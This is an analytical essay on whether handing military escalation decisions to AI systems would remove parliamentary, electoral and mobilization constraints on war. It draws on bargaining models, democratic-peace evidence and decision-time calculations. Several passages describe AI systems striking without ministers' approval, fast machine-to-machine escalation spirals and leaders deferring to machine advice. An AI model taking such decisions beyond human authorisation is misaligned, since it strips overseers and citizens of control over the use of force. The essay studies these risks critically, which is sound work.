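# Would delegating escalation decisions to AI systems remove the domestic constraints that restrain war?

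## The argument and its terms

Leaders who consider going to war face restraints at home. A parliament may have to agree first, voters may punish leaders for a war that goes badly, and the state needs soldiers to fight and taxpayers to pay. Scholars have offered these restraints as one explanation for the democratic peace, the finding that mature democracies rarely fight each other. The restraints all work on people, above all on the leader who decides. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over part of that decision, and militaries already use it for decision support, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The worry is that these restraints would not work on software, which voters cannot remove from office.

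### A clash at sea

Suppose that at ten past two one morning a missile from a shore battery hits a frigate in a disputed strait and kills eleven sailors. The frigate belongs to a parliamentary democracy whose constitution requires parliament to approve the use of force, except to repel an attack. The prime minister is asleep, and the cabinet cannot meet before three. At naval headquarters, a system that combines radar, satellite and signals data estimates a 70 percent chance of a second launch within ten minutes. It also identifies a possible response, a missile strike on the battery, which is next to a barracks in the neighbouring state. The system might only recommend the strike, or it might carry it out, in which case the ministers would hear about it on their way to the meeting.

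The legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2018) discusses a faster case, taken from a New York Times blog, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*. An Estonian border patrol and a Russian one are each accompanied by an armed robot. A soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots have opened fire. Deeks uses the story to ask whether autonomous systems could lead states into armed conflict. On that border, the robots replaced the reflexes of soldiers, since no cabinet could have met within a second. In the strait, the cabinet meets fifty minutes after the hit, so a machine that strikes at eleven minutes past two makes a choice that ministers would otherwise have had a chance to make.

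That choice is an escalation decision, meaning a choice to start using force against another state, to use more force, or to use a new kind of force. The French research institute Ifri similarly describes escalation as the tendency of belligerents to "increase the force or breadth of their attacks". HCSS's *Back to the Brink* distinguishes vertical escalation, a rise in intensity, from horizontal escalation, an extension into another place, time or domain. A strike on the battery would probably be both, since it would answer one missile with several and spread the fighting from the water to the land.

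Shooting down the next incoming missile would not be an escalation decision. Warships have long had machine help with that task. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's Aegis system compresses the sequence from detection to engagement into seconds, while operators select the weapon. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) make roughly the same distinction between automated defences, which tend to be fixed systems that only react to an incoming threat, and systems that machine learning could allow, which would launch counter-attacks with the resources of the entire armed forces.

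### Four degrees of delegation

In this argument, delegation has the broad sense of giving an AI system part of an escalation decision. Leaders have long delegated such decisions to other people. President Eisenhower, for example, gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* cites this case and notes that delegation can diffuse political accountability and that the agent may not act as the leader intended. Giving such authority to a machine also removes the officer who could hesitate, refuse an order, or explain himself to a committee afterwards.

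Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two routes by which existing AI could enter the decision to go to war. Decision-support systems, software that assesses a situation or recommends actions, would inform leaders who remain the "final arbiters". Automated self-defence would let a machine start the fighting. Each route covers two different arrangements, and the outcome of the clash in the strait differs under each of the four.

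The lightest form of delegation is advice. At 2:14 the system reports the risk of a second launch and recommends the strike. The prime minister, now on the telephone, can ask the admiral's opinion, reject the recommendation, or insist on waiting for the cabinet.

When the system prepares the options, it also does the staff work. It selects targets, assigns missiles, estimates the dead on both sides and drafts the orders. The prime minister still decides, but receives three plans that no minister or officer drew up, all of them strikes and all ready to execute. The government could still withdraw the frigate or send a protest through the embassy, but somebody would have to think of it and argue for it against plans that are already complete.

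Pre-authorization is permission, given before a crisis, to use force when stated conditions are met. It moves the human decision to an earlier date. For example, a cabinet might resolve in the spring that the navy's system should immediately strike any shore battery that hits a ship and keeps its targeting radar on. If a battery with a barracks beside it later meets those conditions, the system fires, even though the ministers approved strikes on batteries in general and did not know about the barracks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a nuclear precedent for automating launch decisions.

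Under the last arrangement, the cabinet gives the system a goal, such as protecting the fleet from further attack, and the system decides whether to strike, what to strike and how hard. It may choose the battery, or a command post forty kilometres inland that nobody in the cabinet has heard of. Deeks's *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020) cites the scholar Tim McFarland's point that people tend to call a system autonomous when observers cannot precisely foresee the steps it will take to complete its task.

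These arrangements overlap. Autonomy is a continuum, as Deeks stresses, and a preset rule that depends on "hostile intent" leaves the machine to judge what counts as hostile intent. Advice can also become the decision in practice. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and a prime minister who has just woken up may approve whatever is on the screen. A final order from a human therefore does not prove that a human made the choice.

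### Three kinds of domestic constraint

A domestic constraint is anything inside a state that makes war harder to start or continue, or more damaging to the leader who chooses it. It is more useful to sort constraints by how they act on the leader than by institution, because one institution can restrain in several ways. According to Deeks, legislatures may authorize force in advance, approve or condemn it afterwards, fund it, and oversee its conduct.

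Some constraints require the leader to get consent beforehand, such as a parliamentary vote, a coalition partner's agreement or a minister's countersignature. If the prime minister wants to hit the battery a week after the clash, when the emergency has passed, parliament will have to debate and vote on it, and the government may lose. Even when the leader gets consent, the process takes time, which the other side can use to apologize or withdraw.

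Punishment works differently, because nobody has to act on the night itself. The prime minister thinks of the funerals a wider war would bring and of the autumn election, and holds back. Audience costs, the political penalties a leader faces at home for making a threat and then backing down, also belong in this category, and they discourage careless threats. In all these cases the expectation of blame restrains the leader. It fails if the leader believes that somebody else will be blamed or that the public will never learn what happened.

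The remaining kind of constraint comes from the state's dependence on other people's cooperation. It needs crews to sail, reservists to report and taxpayers to pay. A state's mobilization cost is what it must take from its people in order to fight, and people can raise it by refusing or evading. Responsible Statecraft reports that volunteers had become scarce in Ukraine after two and a half years of war. The government required men aged 25 to 60 to register for possible conscription, and many went into hiding. Ukraine was fighting a defensive war it had not chosen, so the case shows the state's dependence on its people rather than any restraint on starting wars.

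Domestic constraints on war are not unique to democracies. Potter argues in *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk* that elections do little to constrain leaders unless a political opposition and an informed public can force them to respond, and that some autocracies have institutions strong enough to constrain their leaders. Domestic pressure can also push leaders to escalate. Crowds may demand revenge for the eleven sailors, for example. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders build increasingly tough defence policies into their drones, the automated responses trigger one another, and a leader who wants to stop looks weak to voters. An AI system that excluded domestic politics from the decision would remove this pressure as well as the restraint.

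### The premises

With these terms the argument can be set out in four lines, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. Domestic constraints prevent or slow some wars.
2. They work only if an accountable person decides, with time for others to stop the decision, at a visible cost, and in need of other people's help.
3. Delegating escalation decisions to AI systems removes those conditions.
4. So delegation removes the constraints.

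The published work closest to this argument is Deeks's 2020 article on autonomous cyber weapons. She argues that a legislature can hold its executive to the law only if it receives reliable information, is competent to understand it, and has enough time. Once a state deploys an autonomous tool that can reach outside the state's own networks and do substantial harm, there is no opportunity to consult the legislature about particular operations. The four-line argument is broader than hers, which concerns legislatures and government ministries, because it also covers voters, soldiers and taxpayers. It assumes that human judgment informs decisions about conflict, an assumption that *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds underlying theories of war and peace generally.

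The reasoning is valid. If constraints work only under certain conditions, and delegation removes those conditions, then delegation stops the constraints from working. The first premise is not needed for that inference, but it makes the conclusion important, because losing a constraint matters only if it prevented something. The difficulties are in the other two premises.

The premise that a constraint needs all four conditions is too strong for most constraints. A parliamentary vote mainly needs time. Voters can punish a government years later, but they need somebody to blame and losses they can see. A shortage of recruits will hold back a government whether or not anyone can say who gave the order. Each kind of constraint therefore seems to need only some of the four conditions. If so, a machine that takes away one condition disables only the constraints that depend on it, and the word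 "removes" in the conclusion must be replaced with a list of which constraints go and which stay.

The premise about delegation means different things depending on how much is delegated. It is plausible for a system that acts on its own judgment. It is much less plausible for a system that only advises, because the prime minister still decides, the cabinet can still meet, and bereaved families still know whom to blame. Defending the premise with the fully autonomous case and then applying the conclusion to advisory software changes the meaning of "delegation" partway through the argument. Preset rules are harder to classify. Nobody can stop the strike once a rule triggers it, but somebody could have stopped the rule when the cabinet adopted it, provided that parliament knew of it. At that stage, however, there was no pressure from a real case involving specific people and places.

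People also disagree about what accountability means here. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, insists that political and military leaders and legislatures remain responsible, and that guidance from an AI system neither redirects nor dilutes their responsibility. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise holds that leaders must remain accountable for decisions to use force. Both claims are about what leaders owe, so someone who believes the four-line argument can accept them. Punishment restrains leaders only if they expect it, and voters may re-elect a prime minister who wrongly blames a system that had ninety seconds to decide. Erskine herself warns of "misplaced responsibility", the reassuring illusion that the machine can replace the leader as the responsible agent.

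Delegation should also be compared with what a human leader would have done in the same crisis. Without AI, the prime minister might have ordered the same strike by telephone at a quarter past two, under the constitution's exception for repelling attacks. Parliament would have had no more say than under the preset rule. Delegation can remove only the restraints that a human leader would have faced, and in a fast crisis there may be few of them.

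Even if the argument succeeds, delegation would not necessarily produce more wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* grants that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in a brief within Erskine's report, suggest that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognize that the adversary is acting out of fear. A state might lose a domestic restraint but understand its opponent better, and the three premises do not establish which effect would be greater.

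### Delegated decisions and automated forces

Handing decisions to machines and replacing soldiers with machines are different changes, and either can happen alone, though writers often treat them as one. One scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* begins with drones that spare soldiers' lives and ends with AI systems in almost complete control of the fighting.

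Suppose that, in the strait, the system orders the strike on its own judgment and the neighbour responds by closing the waterway. To reopen it, the navy must send crewed ships, call up reservists and ask for money. Delegating the escalation decision took away Parliament's chance to consent to the first strike, but the government still needs its sailors because the forces are still human.

Now suppose the ministers argue for three weeks, put the matter to parliament, win the vote, and send uncrewed boats and ground robots to seize the battery and hold the coast. People made every decision, in public and without haste. But the government has few deaths among its own troops to fear and hardly anyone to conscript. Gartzke (2020) considers this kind of change in *Democracy and Robots*, where he argues that military automation promises to vastly lower the risk of battlefield casualties and can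 also reduce the costs of occupation. He suggests that a second colonial era may follow.

Delegating escalation decisions to AI could weaken two of the four conditions, the presence of an accountable person and the time to object. Automating the forces could weaken the other two, which are the visible losses of war, at least where those are counted in a country's own dead, and the need for other people's help. The premise that delegation removes all four conditions therefore attributes to it effects that robots could have under an entirely human command.

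## Do domestic constraints prevent wars?

The idea that domestic constraints prevent or slow some wars goes back at least to Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that citizens who must consent to a war will be very cautious about starting one, because they would have to fight it, pay for it from their own resources, repair the damage, and carry a national debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off. Kant contrasted them with a ruler who owns the state instead of belonging to it. Such a ruler gives up nothing in a war, not even his dinners, hunting, or country houses, so he can decide on it "as on a pleasure party" and leave the diplomats to justify it.

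Kant made this argument about republics, by which he meant states with a representative government and an executive separate from the legislature. He considered democracy, which he understood as rule by everybody at once, a form of despotism. He also saw that rulers could bypass their citizens. He wanted states to abolish standing armies because he thought they cost so much to keep that rulers went to war to relieve themselves of the burden. He also wanted to forbid borrowing for war, because credit makes it easy for a ruler to fight. In both cases he feared that rulers could go to war while asking little of their citizens at the time, which is much the same as the worry about automated forces.

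Kant's argument requires that war impose serious burdens and that the people who bear them have a say in the decision. Either condition can fail without the other, and in a simple model the two failures have different results.

### The leader's share of gains and costs

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) contains the standard formal version of the idea. Two countries face a possible war, and each knows its chance of winning. In each country one person's choice is decisive. That person might be a monarch, a general or the median voter, and "the leader" will do for all of them. The model needs six quantities:

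- *W* is the wealth of the leader's country, and *V* is the wealth of the opponent.
- *p* is the probability that the leader's country wins.
- *C* is the fraction of its own wealth that a country loses by fighting, whether it wins or not.
- *G* is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes.
- *B* is political bias. It equals the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk.

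The leader prefers war to peace when

*B* × *p* × *G* × *V* > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × *W*

The left side is the expected gains multiplied by the leader's bias, *B*. The right side is the expected losses, which are the certain cost of fighting and the risk of having to hand over part of the country's wealth. When *B* equals 1, the leader weighs gains against losses as the country as a whole would. *B* rises above 1 if the leader keeps more than a fair share of the spoils, or wins glory or power that nobody else enjoys. It can also fall below 1, for example when a leader expects to lose office after a defeat and so gives the losses extra weight.

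In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10 percent of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. Each country's expected gain is 20, which is half of 40. Its expected loss is 30, which is the certain loss of 10 plus half of 40. Because the expected loss exceeds the expected gain by 10, a representative leader stays out of the war. A biased leader compares 20 × *B* with 30, and attacks if *B* is greater than 1.5.

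A leader with a bias of 1.2 receives 1.2 percent of any gains and bears 1 percent of any losses. This leader does not attack either, since the leader's gain of 24 is less than the loss of 30. The decision would reverse if the whole country's losses from war fell enough, or if the leader escaped enough of the losses while the country still bore them in full.

| | *C* | *B* | Gains as the leader weighs them | Expected losses | Does the leader attack? | What the country expects from war |
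|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 1.2 | 24 | 30 | No | −10 |
| War costs a fifth as much | 0.02 | 1.2 | 24 | 22 | Yes | −2 |
| Leader's share of losses halves | 0.10 | 2.4 | 48 | 30 | Yes | −10 |

Both changes lead to a war that would not otherwise have happened, but the harm differs. When war does less damage to the leader's country, the country expects to lose 2. When the leader's share of the losses halves, the country expects to lose the full 10, but this no longer deters the leader. Replacing soldiers with robots works mainly through *C*, because fewer citizens die. Handing the decision to a machine that voters then blame works through *B*, because the deaths and taxes are the same but voters punish the leader less for them at the next election.

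A fall in *C* can lead to war without any failure of domestic restraint. If the leader's country has a 60 percent chance of winning, its expected gains are 24 and its expected losses 26, so an unbiased leader keeps the peace. If the cost of fighting halves, the expected losses drop to 21. The same leader now attacks, and a parliament that shared the country's interests would vote in favour. Kantian constraints protect a country from wars that its own people would not want, but they give much less protection to a weaker neighbour.

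The model is a simplification, and Jackson and Morelli themselves call their treatment of politics "crude". Nobody can measure a president's *B* directly, and glory and territory are hard to express as shares of wealth. The model is useful because it shows that "the cost of war" means two things, and that a new technology could change one without changing the other.

### Why cheaper war leaves less room for a deal

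So far the leaders have only chosen between war and peace, but in practice they can also bargain. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they ever fail to reach a deal. He imagined two states dividing 100 dollars. Either can instead start a war that costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 30 dollars to each side (half of 100, minus 20), and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize, the shares for A that both sides would accept run from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs.

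If the cost of war falls to 5 dollars for each side, war is worth 45 dollars to either state, and the acceptable splits shrink to those that give each between 45 and 55. Two states that agree about the odds should still reach a deal. But when war costs less, a smaller disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. Suppose each state believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning. If war costs each of them 20 dollars, each insists on at least 40, which leaves 20 to bargain over. If war costs each of them 5 dollars, each insists on at least 55, and their demands add up to more than the 100 dollars at stake.

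Fearon explains that such disagreements last because states have private information about their weapons, plans and willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff about all three. He adds that a state may also reject a good deal because it does not trust the other side to keep it.

Suppose only one side acquires cheap forces, so that war would cost it 5 dollars and its opponent 20. That side demands at least 45 dollars, while the opponent would still settle for 30. The range of deals both would accept narrows from one end, which probably gives the side with the robots a better bargain and adds some risk of war.

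Fearon treated each state as a single actor and set aside leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while others suffer its losses, although he thought such cases "very important empirically". Jackson and Morelli include such leaders in their bargaining model. They prove that two leaders without this bias never fight if one can pay the other and the recipient can commit to peace afterwards. They call this the unbiased peace and offer it as an explanation of the democratic peace, assuming that democracies have less biased leaders on average.

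In their numerical example, an unbiased leader facing a leader with a bias of 3 can buy peace for exactly 10, the amount the unbiased leader's country would expect to lose by fighting. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war, because both prefer to fight. Citizens may therefore want a leader who is less restrained than they are, since such a leader can collect payments from cautious neighbours. But if the winner's prize turns out to be 60 percent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the leader with a bias of 3 wants more than the neighbour will pay, and the countries fight. A state that loosened the restraints on its leader could thus win concessions for years and consider the policy a success before a change like this led to war.

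### The statistical evidence

To find out whether real leaders behave this way, researchers mostly study pairs of states, called dyads. They classify each state's regime year by year and count the conflicts within each kind of pair. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, traces this research back to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent states with elected governments. However, there were few such governments for most of the period, and in the world wars they were on the same side.

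The main statistical doubt is that something else may cause both democracy and peace. Democracies tend to be rich, to trade with one another and to belong to the same alliances. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain away the whole link between democracy and peace. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

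This makes it hard to dismiss the democratic peace as a side effect of trade or wealth, but it does not establish that domestic constraints cause the peace. The Stanford review describes several rival mechanisms. Bruce Russett suggested that democracies extend their habits of peaceful compromise to one another, and that checks and balances and public debate slow the decision to use force, which leaves time for a settlement. John Owen emphasized that citizens and elites trust states they regard as liberal. In Fearon's 1994 model of audience costs, democracies avoid war because their threats are easier to believe. All of these mechanisms would produce peace between democracies, but only some depend on leaders fearing the public at home.

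Term limits allow a narrower test, because a president who cannot stand again has less to fear from voters while the country remains a democracy with the same trade and allies. In 2014, the economists Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi published a study combining the term limits of 177 countries between 1816 and 2001 with records of conflicts between states. They report in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017) that pairs of democracies in which at least one country has term limits are as prone to conflict as pairs that include autocracies. They also found that in democracies that allow two terms, conflict is more likely in the second.

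The comparison between countries is the weaker of the two, because countries do not adopt term limits at random. Those that do may have a history of domineering presidents or other troubles that also make conflict likely. Comparing first and second terms removes many of these differences. It still cannot isolate the effect of term limits, because second-term leaders also have more experience and have already won re-election, and either could make them bolder.

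*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler et al., 2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and likewise found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts. Recessions also made leaders more likely to start a conflict, but only if they could still be re-elected. Political scientists call this diversionary war, a fight that distracts voters from trouble at home. Elections therefore discourage conflict in general but encourage it in bad economic times. The study counted militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so its evidence concerns the early steps of a conflict more than full-scale war.

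If voters restrain leaders, it should also matter who the voters are. In *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), Joslyn Barnhart and co-authors pooled the results of survey experiments and found that women are generally less willing than men to support making threats or starting a conflict. They then used data on conflicts between states to test whether countries behaved differently once women could vote. They also considered other explanations, including that peace leads to women's suffrage and that the world became more peaceful over the same decades.

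Barnhart and Robert Trager later argued at book length that democracies in which women vote are less likely to go to war. In her review of the book, *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, the historian Mona Siegel (2023) found the argument "persuasive, if not perfect". She begins with a complicating example from the outbreak of the First World War, when the president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage told members to put aside their campaign for the vote. A group can be more peaceful than average in surveys and still rally to a particular war. Even so, the suffrage research connects a state's conduct to the preferences of the people who can vote its leader out, which the democratic peace alone does not do.

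### The wars that democracies start

Democracies have not avoided conflict with non-democracies, as Kant's reasoning implies they should, given that citizens have to fight and pay in a war against any enemy. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali examined disputes, conflicts and wars from 1816 to 1976 and, according to the Democracy Action Lab review, found no strong relationship between a country's type of regime and its involvement in conflict. Democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, and they did start conflicts with non-democracies, but they were less likely to escalate.

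This is a serious objection to the claim that domestic constraints make democracies peaceful in general, but a weaker one to the claim that they prevent some wars. The bias model may explain the pattern. The unbiased peace requires an unbiased leader on each side, and a constrained leader who faces an unconstrained one may find no payment large enough to prevent a war. Constrained leaders will also start wars when the odds are good and the expected losses are small, as in the example with a 60 percent chance of winning. In Owen's account, the public also sometimes supports a war against a state it regards as illiberal. On this reading, domestic constraints affect which wars a democracy fights, and they restrain it least when it expects small losses.

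Selection also makes it hard to measure how much domestic constraints prevent wars. In the worked example, an unbiased leader attacks only if the chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent, while a leader with a bias of 3 attacks if it exceeds about 31 percent. Constrained leaders should therefore fight fewer wars and win a larger share of them, and Potter notes broad agreement among political scientists that democracies do both. But datasets of wars omit the wars that leaders chose not to start, so counting the wars that democracies fought will miss much of what the constraints did. A good record of victories doesn't prove that constraints were at work either, because democracies may win for other reasons, such as wealth or better allies.

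Christopher Layne looked for direct evidence of restraint in four crises in which democracies nearly fought each other, including the Trent affair of 1861 between Britain and the United States and the same countries' dispute over Venezuela's boundary in 1895 and 1896. He found calculations of power and national interest in government records and leaders' statements, but little sign in public opinion or parliamentary debate of a norm against fighting another democracy. His cases count heavily against the idea that democracies keep the peace out of mutual respect. They count less against Kant's argument that citizens avoid war because it is expensive, since a leader who backs away from an expensive war with a strong opponent is behaving much as Kant would expect. Four crises are also too few to show how often constraints matter.

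Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism explains most of the peace that others credit to democracy. In his account, rich states hold their wealth in mobile and intangible forms that an invader cannot easily seize, and open financial markets give them ways to settle disputes without war. If he is right, much of the peace among rich democracies would continue even without their domestic constraints. Imai and Lo's result makes it unlikely that economic ties explain all of the peace among democracies, but they could well explain part of it.

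It is harder to establish that democracy causes peace rather than the reverse. Peace may make it easier for countries to become and remain democracies, since a threatened state has reasons to concentrate power, censor the press and postpone elections. A test for hidden common causes does not rule this out. The term-limit studies are less vulnerable to this problem, because a constitution usually fixes the date of a president's last term long before anyone knows what crises will occur during it.

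### Elites as the effective check

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that democratic leaders answer mainly to legislators, military commanders and senior officials, rather than to the voters who restrain them in most accounts of the democratic peace. Most voters know little about foreign policy until somebody tells them, and a crisis may be over before they form an opinion. Legislators, commanders and officials can withhold votes or resources, resign, or tell the press that a war is going badly, so leaders bargain with them. An operation that these elites accept may go ahead without much public support.

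Saunders's argument changes what premise 1 claims, because whether elites restrain a leader depends on who the elites are. Some are more hawkish than the public, and a leader may start or prolong a war to keep their support. In the bias model, a leader who depends on a defence minister who wants to fight could have a higher *B* than one who depends only on voters.

Voters and elites also depend on each other. Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues found in a 2017 study, summarized in the Stanford review, that competition from a viable opposition makes leaders hesitate before starting a conflict with another democracy. Opposition politicians are members of the elite, but they threaten the government because they could win votes. Their criticism would worry it much less if voters could no longer punish it. Voters, in turn, might never learn that the government had done anything wrong if elites fell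 silent.

Delegation would affect the inner circle sooner than voters, because ministers, commanders and advisers have influence before and during a decision, while voters mostly act later. In the strait, a machine that struck before the cabinet met would bypass the inner circle immediately, but voters would still have the autumn election.

### Constraints in autocracies

If elites do much of the restraining, some autocracies should be restrained as well. The bias model allows for this because elections are not part of it. An oligarchy has a low political bias if its middle-ranking member would bear a fair share of a war's losses, while an elected president who expects a victory to save his career has a high one. Jackson and Morelli therefore attribute peace to the absence of political bias rather than to democracy itself.

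The political scientist Jessica Weeks has done the best-known work on this question. She sorts autocracies by whether elites can remove the leader and whether the regime's leading figures are civilians or soldiers. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a civilian regime whose elites could remove the leader, as they did with Khrushchev in 1964. In Iraq, nobody around Saddam Hussein could do the same. Weeks found that civilian regimes whose elites can remove the leader are about as reluctant to start conflicts as democracies are. Personal dictatorships and military juntas start more conflicts, even though a junta's members can remove their leader. Weeks argues that officers tend to see force as normal and effective, so they are less inclined to punish a leader for using it.

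The juntas show that people who can punish a leader for going to war may not want to. A domestic constraint prevents a war only if the people who can impose it oppose the war. This applies to voters, ministers and generals, and it explains why the same institution can restrain one government and push another towards war.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose approach Jackson and Morelli contrast with their own, hold that democratic leaders need a larger coalition to stay in power and so have more to lose from a defeat. If small coalitions can also restrain leaders, as Weeks's findings suggest, a one-party state that delegated escalation decisions to AI could lose a domestic restraint, just as a democracy could. A personal dictatorship has few such restraints to begin with, so it would lose much less.

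### How strong the premise is

Premise 1 is only that domestic constraints prevent or slow some wars, and the evidence for that is good. The finding that democracies rarely fight each other is among the best supported in the study of war. The term-limit studies link at least part of this peace to leaders' fear of losing office, and research on autocracies suggests that domestic constraints can also restrain regimes without free elections.

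The evidence for stronger versions of the premise is much weaker. There is no good evidence that domestic constraints make democracies peaceful towards weak or undemocratic opponents, and nobody can say how many wars they have prevented. The broad statistics also do not measure how much legislatures, voters, soldiers and cabinet colleagues each contribute to restraint, and the argument about AI depends on that breakdown.

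## How machine advice shortens and shapes the decision

A parliament or cabinet can stop a leader from escalating only if it hears of the decision in time and has a real choice to make. Even if no machine has permission to fire, machine advice could leave people too little time to object, and it could determine in advance which options they debate.

### The decision-time budget

Decision time is the period between learning of a threat and the last moment when a leader can still choose a response. It equals the time until the attack lands minus the time needed to detect and identify the threat, inform the people who decide, and carry out their order.

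Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a nuclear missile usually hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch. The table compares a missile that takes 28 minutes with an army that needs 60 days to gather on a border and attack. Both of the table's figures are invented, but the slow case is realistic, since Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before it invaded in February 2022.

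| | Ballistic missile | Troop build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the blow lands | 28 minutes | 60 days |
| Detecting and identifying the threat | 6 minutes | 10 days |
| Informing the people who decide | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Carrying out the response | 9 minutes | 20 days |
| Decision time | 8 minutes | 29 days |
| Decision time if AI halves detection | 11 minutes | 34 days |

Faster analysis changes little for the legislature in either case. Against the missile, AI gives the leader 11 minutes instead of 8. The extra three minutes might be enough to consult another adviser, but no parliament can meet in 11 minutes. During the build-up, AI adds five days to the month that parliament, the newspapers and allied governments already had for debating what to do.

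Machine advice matters most in crises that last between a few minutes and a few hours. In the strait, if a system recommends a strike within four minutes, a cabinet that meets at three may not get to make the decision. The cabinet would still get to decide if the system showed that the ship could defend itself until then.

The deadline also depends on a state's own forces. The calculation assumes that the response must begin before the attack lands, which is true if the attack could destroy the weapons needed to respond. A state with missiles on submarines can wait to find out what happened before deciding. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists time for human review as a feature of lower-risk nuclear uses of AI. A government can sometimes create that time without improving its software, by buying forces that can survive an attack.

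### Why each side speeds up

When a state speeds up its own attack, the blow lands earlier and its opponent has less time to decide. If the frigate's navy uses AI to fire sooner after an order, its ministers gain a few minutes that the neighbour's ministers lose, which gives the neighbour a reason to buy similar software. Once both navies have it, the two governments may have no more time than before, and both depend on machines to keep the time they have. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that states will adopt AI throughout their national security agencies to gain "decision advantages over their rivals".

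A government may automate even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose it values the outcome at 10 if both sides keep slow human review, 8 if it alone automates, 4 if both automate, and 0 if only its rival automates. If *q* is the probability that the rival has automated, keeping human review is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, and automating is worth 8 × (1 − *q*) + 4 × *q*. Automating is the better choice once *q* exceeds one third, so the government may automate even when it thinks the rival probably has not.

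Suspicion matters so much here because outsiders can count missile launchers but cannot easily see how long an officer considers a recommendation before approving it. Luba Zatsepina, in a brief within Erskine's report, expects competition over AI in nuclear command to become an arms race. Erskine and Miller add a commercial motive, since American technology companies sell AI to the military and promote the idea of a race with China, which helps them argue against regulation.

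Two fast systems can also escalate before anyone intervenes. Suppose each side's system responds to the other within two seconds, and an officer needs a minute to notice and switch one of them off. The systems can make 30 moves in that minute. If each move is 10 percent stronger than the one before, the last is about 17 times as strong as the original provocation. If each move is 10 percent weaker, the exchange has almost died out by then. The outcome depends on rules written before the crisis and on how the two sides' rules interact, which neither side can test alone. Physical supplies limit such a spiral more at sea, where a ship soon runs out of missiles, than in cyber operations.

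Erskine and Miller describe three scenarios by Deeks in which autonomous systems start a war by mistake. In the first, a system has a flaw. In the second, an enemy has corrupted a system's data. In the third, rival systems interact in a way that neither state intended. Deeks imagines underwater vehicles that escalate partly because one cannot interpret a warning shot. A warning shot works because people understand that the other side could have hit them and chose not to. Software that only distinguishes attacks from non-attacks would not detect that restraint.

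Such a mistake may also be harder to repair. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the possibility that a state would retaliate mainly to punish its rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. A government that delegates to save time might then lose a traditional way out of a crisis, which is to blame an officer's mistake and apologize.

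### How faster analysis could leave more time

Advocates of AI in early warning want to use its speed to give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that if AI can extend decision time by improving warning and surveillance, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, considers an algorithm that would support restraint by providing compelling evidence that an alert is false. Benjamin Zala, in another brief in Erskine's report, suggests that pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A state with that confidence would have much less reason to hurry.

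Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save time in practice, because somebody has to check its output before acting on it. In the missile example, four minutes of checking would turn the three-minute gain into a one-minute loss, leaving the leader with seven minutes. But leaders must check a human analyst's warning too, so the checking counts against AI only if its output is harder to verify. Amoroso and colleagues argue that it is, because the reasoning is often opaque and the systems can make errors that a person would easily avoid.

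They also point out that high average accuracy does not establish that a particular alarm is correct. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, the system produces about 100 false alarms for every real one. During a severe crisis, with a daily chance of one in 100, about ten alarms in eleven are real. The sensors are equally accurate in both periods, but the political situation changes how likely an alarm is to be real. A leader who considers only the system's accuracy will miss this, and judging the political situation may take longer than reading the sensors.

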